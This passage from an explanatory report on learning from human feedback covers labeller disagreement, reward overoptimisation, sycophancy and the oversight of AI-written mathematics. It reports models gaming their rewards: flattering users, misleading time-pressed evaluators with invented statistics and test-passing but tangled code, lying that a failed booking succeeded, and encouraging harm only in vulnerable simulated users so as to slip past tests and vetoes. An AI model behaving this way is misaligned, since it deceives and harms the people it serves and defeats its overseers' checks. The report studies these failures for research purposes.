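The percentages add up to more than 100 because a disagreement can have several causes. Differences over length, format and style are the largest group, and about a fifth of cases involve a vague request. Some of the cases involving errors can be explained by one labeller missing a fault that another catches, but two people can also see the same fault and disagree about how much it matters. Disputes over refusals look most like differences in values. They appear mainly in MultiPref, which includes prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, so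 the share of disagreement that comes from values depends on what people are asked to judge. Sorting disagreements by cause also takes judgement, and the researchers' own labels matched only moderately well.

Better instructions can raise agreement. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers studied a shared list of human values, then independently labelled the values in 200 preferences. They scored 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they were naming the values in a text, not saying which text they liked. A rule such as "prefer the shorter reply" would also produce high agreement, even if half the readers wanted more detail.

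People are also inconsistent in their own ratings. In PRISM, participants rated replies with a slider from 1 to 100. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that the typical participant gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of their pairs of similar prompts. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Some of this may reflect real differences between the prompts, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider adds noise. Still, it isn't safe to assume that each score reflects a stable value.

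Some differences in values remain when the topic is held constant. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even within clusters of prompts on the same topic. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked whether God exists.

### Whose views a model reflects

Kirk and colleagues also tested how much the choice of judges matters. They drew small groups from a sample of Americans roughly matched to the census, let each group choose its highest-rated model, and measured how other people had rated that model. Smaller groups tended to choose worse models for the population. When the group contained only men, everyone else tended to be less satisfied with the chosen model. Groups of 100 white Americans chose models that did well with the population overall, but non-white people were worse off than when a representative group of the same size chose.

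No model was the first choice of a majority. Americans who saw the most popular model beside three others chosen at random preferred it 45 percent of the time. The models were from 2023 and their replies were limited to about 50 words, so the rankings are out of date. The finding that rankings depend on who is asked has held up better.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies to everyday requests. Some choices set traditional values against secular ones, and others set economic and physical security against individual self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all of their replies leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. The range of the models'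 replies matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. GPT-4o classified the models' replies, and it was right on 80 to 91 percent of replies with known labels.

This narrow range also limits what developers can learn from feedback. Suppose someone struggling with a loss asks for comfort based on their faith. If all four replies are secular, developers can't learn about that wish from the person's choice. Sets of four ordinary replies included a traditional one 15 percent of the time, on average. Asking the model to write all four at once, with diverse values, raised this to 60 percent.

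The researchers used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide.

*PLURAL* (2026) covers more countries at lower cost by turning answers from an international values survey into about 500,000 synthetic preferences for 20 countries. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged replies from models trained on this data to be more representative of their national values. This is encouraging, but the data still depends on a program's estimate of how someone's view on family or religion would affect their choice between two chatbot replies.

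### When the majority's choice harms the minority

Even with representative labellers, a developer still has the problem of combining their judgements. Suppose 100 people ask whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. For 60 of them the combination is safe, and they mildly prefer a quick "yes, that's fine" (reply A) to a question about their tablets (reply B). The other 40 take tablets that make A harmful, and they choose B.

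The Bradley–Terry model, which turns choices into scores, puts A ahead by

ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

If each person in the majority gains 1 from A, each person in the minority loses 10, and everyone gets 0 from B, the total value of A is 60 − 400 = −340, so B is much better by this measure. But if the loss were 1,000 instead of 10, the comparisons would still be 60 to 40 and the gap would still be 0.41, because the comparisons record which option each person prefers but not how much that person stands to gain or lose.

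Training can then enlarge the majority's advantage. Suppose the reference model assigns A and B equal probability, and β, which sets the penalty for moving away from that model, is 0.1. The best policy then gives A about 98 percent of the time. If only 10 percent of the labellers came from the group at risk, the reward gap would be 2.2, and the policy would almost never ask about the tablets.

Ratings could show how much more the choice matters to one group than to another. If a 60% majority rates A at 70, the minority rates it at 5, and everyone rates B at 60, A averages 44 and loses to B. But one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50, and people who know how the scores will be used have a reason to exaggerate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that contributors can influence the result through how they label and which comparisons they provide.

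### When no ranking fits

Suppose instead that three groups of equal size rank three replies:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each group is consistent, but two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these choices, A's score would have to be ln 2, or about 0.69, above B's, B's the same amount above C's, and C's the same amount above A's. This is impossible, because A's score would then be 2.08 above itself.

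If the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair, the reward model fits the data best by giving all three replies the same score. If the developer happens to collect twice as many comparisons between A and B as between the other pairs, the best-fitting scores become 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives the replies equal probability, this imbalance in the data makes the best policy produce A about 75 percent of the time, although two-thirds of people prefer C to A.

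*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) connects this problem to the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. In this case there is no Condorcet winner, which is an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains that a winner can still exist if the cycle is among the other options, although no reward model can reproduce the full set of preferences.

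It's unclear how common these cycles are in practice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, under general preferences, cycles become nearly certain as the number of annotators grows. But the likelihood depends heavily on the assumptions. If a very large crowd ranks three replies at random, the chance of a cycle is about 9 percent, and real people's rankings aren't random.

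A reward model can also contradict majority preferences that contain no cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red wins seven votes across all the comparisons and blue wins six, because everyone prefers red to green. Bradley–Terry training ranks options by these totals when every pair is compared equally often, so it puts red first.

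### What developers could do instead

One remedy is to train reward models to predict both an average score and how widely people's scores will vary, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues did. They measured how well each model could tell divisive pairs from pairs with high agreement, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.615 and an ordinary one 0.458, and the new model predicted which reply people preferred at least as accurately. It would still miss many divisive pairs, though. Training such a model also requires several judgements per pair, while most of InstructGPT's comparisons had one. In the ibuprofen example, it might detect the split between the groups but not that one of them faced harm.

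Developers would also have to change how they evaluate models. In the same study, an AI judge named a winner in 73 percent of pairs where labellers agreed and 76 percent where they strongly disagreed. The researchers also examined six vague requests that one model had answered with a clarifying question, and an AI judge marked that model down in five of them. An assistant that learned to ask about the tablets could therefore lose marks for asking.

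Personalisation avoids some conflicts by giving people different answers. An assistant could ask one user about their tablets and reassure another, provided it knew what each was taking. Personalisation requires personal data and enough feedback from each user. The median participant provided 6 conversations in PRISM and 26 in Community Alignment, more than many users would volunteer. Personalisation also can't settle questions where one person's preferred answer affects somebody else. Kirk and colleagues add that people may prefer things that are bad for them, for example because they lack information.

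Another option is a different voting rule. *Jackpot!* proposes a maximal lottery, which picks replies at random with probabilities that no alternative can beat in a majority vote. In the three-way cycle, it would pick each reply a third of the time. This is fair to the groups, but the same question could get different answers at different times. In the ibuprofen example, it would always pick A, because a majority prefers it.

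*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes making the policy reflect each group's share of the population. If the policy therefore gave A 60 percent of the time, 24 percent of all users would be at risk and receive the harmful reply, compared with 40 percent if it always gave A. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) mentions methods that take account of groups directly. One of them, MaxMin-RLHF, is designed to do as well as possible for the worst-served group, so it would choose B here. But the developer has to identify the groups and measure their gains and losses on a common scale, and a very small group could block an answer that helps almost everyone else.

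Voting theory also applies imperfectly to language models. Dai and Fleisig's *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas an assistant can write an almost unlimited number of replies and each labeller sees only a few. The reward model has to generalise to the rest, which can introduce new failures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that when rewards are a weighted sum of a reply's features, Bradley–Terry training can rank a reply above one that every labeller prefers. Later work fixes this by reweighting the comparisons in the loss.

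Finally, people could discuss the principles before anyone labels replies. Kirk and colleagues note that group deliberation may produce different results from asking people one at a time. In the ibuprofen case, members of the majority might accept an extra question once they heard how the quick answer could harm others. That is a good reason to try deliberation, but there is much less evidence of its effect on trained models than for the statistical methods. It also takes time, and participants would have to decide how much inconvenience to accept in return for the protection. Even if they agreed that an assistant should ask before giving risky advice, somebody would still have to decide which advice counts as risky.

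## What goes wrong when a system is trained for human approval?

Training for approval can go wrong in three ways. The reward model can give high scores to replies that people would reject. People can misjudge a reply and approve of something false or harmful. And the system can influence people until they approve of what it does. The difference matters because collecting more judgements helps correct a reward model's mistakes but does much less when the judgements themselves are wrong.

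All three are forms of reward hacking, and they illustrate Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward is unhackable if no change to the policy could raise it while making the true result worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2022 result that, trivial cases aside, an unhackable reward must rank all policies in the same order as the true goal does. A developer who could write such a reward would already know what people want in every case, and would have little need for their feedback.

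### When the reward model misreads people

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy finds replies that its reward model overrates. Measuring it is expensive because researchers would have to pay people for fresh judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against one of the small models and tracked how the gold score changed.

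They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n replies and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so a larger n means stronger optimisation. With both methods, the small model's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, these curves fit the gold score well:

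best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the small model's errors reduce it later. This β is unrelated to the penalty in RLHF. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = exp(α ÷ β − 1).

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 0.63 with about 12 replies to choose from, and falls back to 0, where it started, with about 1,400. With a better reward model, whose β is 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 replies. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

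They also printed the replies chosen for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 replies was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which raised the small model's score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Most people would disagree with that score. The gold model stood in for the truth in this experiment, but it was itself a reward model and could be wrong.

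Part of the shortfall arises because the highest-scoring of many replies is usually both good and overrated by chance. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in quality. This effect would slow the improvement but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the policy moving away from the replies in the training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length will keep rewarding longer replies, even beyond the longest in the comparisons.

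Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The usual divergence penalty did not help, because at any given distance from the starting policy, policies trained with it had no higher gold scores than policies trained without it. Its effect was like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds, how well the penalty works depends on how accurately the developer guesses where the gold score peaks.

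Aouad and colleagues examined how much more data helps, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 8.0 to 12.6, so by this formula a hundred times more data increases the improvement by about 25 percent.

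The timing of comparisons may matter more than their number. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of pausing to gather fresh comparisons on the current policy's replies and train a new reward model. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, the gold score is βd ln k higher than with one round. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, reinforcement learning against a single reward model reaches a peak gold score of 1.36, while two rounds over the same distance reach 2.30. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, but it fits what researchers saw in practice. Christiano's Pong agents went wrong when all their comparisons came from the start of training, and Anthropic's weekly retraining improved its assistant.

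Developers can also train several reward models and score each reply cautiously, for example by taking the lowest of their scores. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such ensembles reduced overoptimisation. An ensemble helps when the models make different mistakes. If one model gives a garbled reply a 2 and the others give it −1, the reply scores −1 and the policy isn't rewarded for writing it. But if all the models learned from labellers who favoured long replies, they will probably overrate length.

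Overoptimization also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes how results rise and fall under DPO and similar methods. It used GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both defined quality as whatever the gold model preferred. Aouad's group also tried labels with random errors, but neither group used labels that were systematically wrong about quality. Gao's group notes that real labellers may choose a reply that only appears to be what they want, and that the group's results do not account for this.

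### When people misjudge the output

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. The assistants also reviewed an argument more favorably if the user claimed to like it.

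To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled the replies on 23 features, such as whether they were truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model then predicted people's choices from those labels. It was right 71.3 percent of the time on new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

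The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that corrected the user with persuasive replies that agreed. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored agreement above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These rates are for unusually convincing falsehoods, each the best of 4,096 attempts. But the crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and a user who does may be more likely to prefer agreement.

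The researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the reward model scored. With this change, the model picked truthful replies more often, but it was still much worse than an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75 percent of the time. The ideal judge did so about 25 percent of the time, presumably because none of the available replies was truthful in those cases.

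Human preferences are not the only source of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and only some forms of sycophancy increased during it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every model trained further as an assistant did so to some extent. If the user named an alternative, most of these assistants gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training includes learning from examples as well as from preferences, so the study doesn't show that preferences alone cause this behavior.

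It is also hard to tell whether a model is being sycophantic when it changes its answer after a user objects, since the user may be right. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy and notes that they don't check whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

A reply can also mislead people without flattering them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers and another trained on general chatbot comparisons. For the programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly used simple tests to check programs. They then gave 35 experienced readers three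 minutes to judge each answer and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were mistaken, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
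| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. On the questions, people also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments, and to write tangled programs that passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try. The evaluators put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs and writing slightly more tests for them.

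When Wen and colleagues instead based the reward on whether answers were actually correct, the answers improved and misled people far less often. So the problem came from the original reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the exact rates may not apply to current assistants. But developers who spot-check outputs are also short of time and could make the same mistakes.

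Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each judge has a 70 percent chance of accepting a certain wrong answer, about the rate in the first row of the table after training. A majority of three independent judges would accept it 78 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven 92 percent. If each judge had only a 30 percent chance of being fooled, a majority of eleven would accept it just 8 percent of the time. Adding judges helps when most people can see the error. When most can't, it makes things worse, and developers need a way to check the answer itself, or judges with more time, knowledge or assistance.

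### When the system changes the people who judge it

A paid labeller usually judges replies to somebody else's question, and the model has no information about the labeller. A user reveals beliefs, worries and weaknesses in the conversation, and may act on the reply before rating it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model could learn from such conversations and ratings. They used other language models to simulate the users, because the experiment could have harmed real people.

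They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had ordinary safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who in effect gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. An algorithm designed for such single ratings then made well-rated replies more likely, and the next round began with the updated model.

In one scenario, the assistant tried and failed to book a ticket. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who tried it would enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try it. This is the clearest example of a system changing the people who judge it, although Williams and colleagues acknowledge that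 the scenario was unrealistic.

In another experiment, which used therapy-like conversations, 2 percent of users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and gave positive feedback when it encouraged drug use or violence. The model learned to encourage this behavior in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when it wasn't told directly that a user was gullible. Such selective harm is easy to miss. If 2 percent of conversations are harmful, a developer who reads 50 at random has a 36 percent chance of seeing none of the harmful ones.

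Standard tests also often missed the harmful behavior. The trained models mostly scored about the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and those trained with users of whom only 2 percent were vulnerable showed no difference. When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, the text almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed in examples of safe behaviour from existing datasets, which made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations but improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so the scores could give a developer false confidence. They then used another language model as a judge to veto harmful conversations before training, whatever rating the user had given. Some versions of the judge had a general instruction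 to look for harm, and one had a written constitution. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. A veto stops only the behaviour that the judge can recognise as harmful, and training then reinforces whatever gets past the judge. In the booking scenario, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of wanting one, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

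Collecting more ratings from the same users would not stop the manipulation, because each rating rewards it again. The evidence on how much this happens with real users is weaker, because simulated users may be easier or harder to influence than people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI later explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

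The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the product's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already trained on a mixture of rewards, including ones for correctness, safety, and whether users liked the reply. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first post, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

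A small example shows how an added reward can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives 1 to a reply that asks which blood pressure tablets a user takes and 0.3 to "yes, that's fine", while a reward learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the ratings reward counts for 20 percent of the total, the question scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.42. Raising its share to 60 percent makes the quick yes score higher, by 0.66 to 0.52. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights in these posts, or an experiment that removes only the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shift that data caused.

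Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, but the company's release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive test results, despite the testers' unease.

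The A/B test protected poorly against this fault because its measures included the same kind of ratings that the update had trained the model to improve. A larger test would have measured people's approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the replies were good for them.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the hidden instructions given to the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

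OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. This addresses the actual failure, because it gives somebody's judgement of the replies priority over users' approval. The company also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help if people come to regret flattery, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a system that has longer to influence people may become better at winning it. Williams and colleagues tried training over longer conversations and saw no significant increase in harm, though they suspect their training method was too unstable to reveal one.

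### What happened after the rollback

Later models appear to have improved unevenly. In April 2026, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini tended to support users' delusions, including when users asked about stopping psychiatric medication. Claude and GPT-5.2 interrupted such conversations and advised people to seek help, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства*, a Russian news report. This suggests that training on feedback doesn't inevitably produce such dangerous sycophancy, although the comparison doesn't show which change in training made the difference.

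The rollback had replaced one version of GPT-4o with another, and the model stayed in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026. By then OpenAI faced lawsuits over the model's behaviour. On 6 November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, an anonymous Japanese site that cites the Associated Press. More cases followed in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight US states have also sued, according to a Reuters report cited in Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After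 ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

That article concerns a suit filed on 27 October 2026 by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy who died in February. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. The Insider, citing The New York Times, reports that Wan told the chatbot about her anxiety over the withdrawal at least 158 times. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older model. The company had not yet answered in court, and the allegations are unproven. Even if a court accepts them, they would show that the chatbot gave dangerous advice, but not that it learned to do so from thumbs-up data.

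In their lawsuit, the parents argue that advice on prescription drugs should have had the same hard limit as reproducing copyrighted text, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave, forbids reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user wants, but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice less authority. A hard limit might have prevented the advice, but only if training and testing had made the model follow it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update.

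## How can people judge work they cannot check unaided?

Wen and colleagues' models misled people who had only minutes to check each answer and might have caught the errors with more time. But models now also produce work that very few people can judge, however long they have, so the quality of feedback on it is limited by the ability of those few.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Human review is much slower. The mathematician Melissa Lee notes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that some long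 technical papers take years to review.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) looked at 38 of the families and listed 19 as having their headline result in Lean, including one on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. Five others had only companion results in Lean. These labels are based on what the files appeared to contain, and not all the files were compiled for the study. OpenAI had set a higher standard in August, when all the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had Lean proofs.

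The remaining results depend on human readers. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some errors, possibly serious, mainly among the proofs without a Lean check.

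Few people can look for those errors. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts linked to his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A colleague of Lee's couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Good prose can make errors harder to find. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, points out that models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still have a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to spot.

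Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise systems whose work they can't judge unaided. Most assume that judging work is easier than doing it, and some also assume that truth is easier to defend than error.

### What a computer check leaves to people

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that a day later, the organisation that develops Lean said it had full confidence in the proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that two independently written checkers also accepted it. But the mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human understands it yet.

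People can therefore have good reason to believe a theorem whose proof they can't follow. They still have to check that the statement in Lean means what they think, which is a much smaller job, but people make mistakes in it. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11. In seven others, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption the theorem needed.

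A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written version is right. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a user who gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When the user asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, and the code passed even though the user's written argument was still wrong.

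The same researchers found mismatches between the paper and the Lean check for OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one place, the paper claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. Readers therefore can't rely on the Lean check to confirm that the paper is right, though the mismatches don't show that it's wrong.

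Lean can't check whether an assistant gave sensible advice about ibuprofen or wrote a fair summary of a report. People need help judging such work themselves.

### Breaking the work into parts

A person who can't judge a whole piece of work may be able to judge its parts. OpenAI tested this with books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. Labellers wrote and compared summaries for individual steps, so they could train the model without reading entire books.

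The researchers asked people who had read the books to rate the summaries out of 7. About 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, roughly the average for a human-written summary. Many of its summaries read like lists of events. Labellers had been able to judge each part, but accurate parts don't always make a coherent summary.

Small error rates also add up. If an argument has 200 parts and a checker has a 1 percent chance of missing a fatal error in each, the chance that at least one error gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The withdrawn manuscripts show how one such error can affect other work that builds on it.

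*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) examines AI agents that share intermediate results. When the agents reviewed their own work, they rejected 3 of 831 submissions. A separate verifier later rejected 20 of 206 selected records, so self-review clearly missed many errors. Because the records weren't selected at random, the overall error rate could be higher or lower than in this sample.

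The way a model divides its work may not suit human readers. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured Lean proofs from OpenAI's library and from mathlib, the main library that Lean's users maintain. Intermediate claims lengthened 40 percent of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13 percent of mathlib's.

### Judging each step of the reasoning

People can check a mathematical solution step by step. Feedback on each step can penalise two mistakes that cancel out, whereas feedback on the final answer alone rewards the solution. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two kinds of feedback gave similar rates of wrong answers on school-level problems, but that sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it.

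Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI studied harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Labellers marked each step of a solution as good, bad or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. A reward model learned to predict the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of those probabilities. Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.90. If one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.27, even if the final answer is right.

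For each of 500 test problems, a language model wrote 1,860 solutions and a reward model trained on step-by-step feedback chose one. The chosen solution had the correct answer 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6 percent for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller, better-matched comparison, with a large reward model in place of the labellers. Step-by-step feedback also produced better results in that comparison.

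This experiment used the reward models only to choose between finished solutions. DeepSeek's researchers later tried rewarding individual steps during reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists this among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and the policy again learned to exploit the reward model. But a research proof has no final number that a program could check instead, so someone or something still has to judge the steps.

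### Asking a model for criticism

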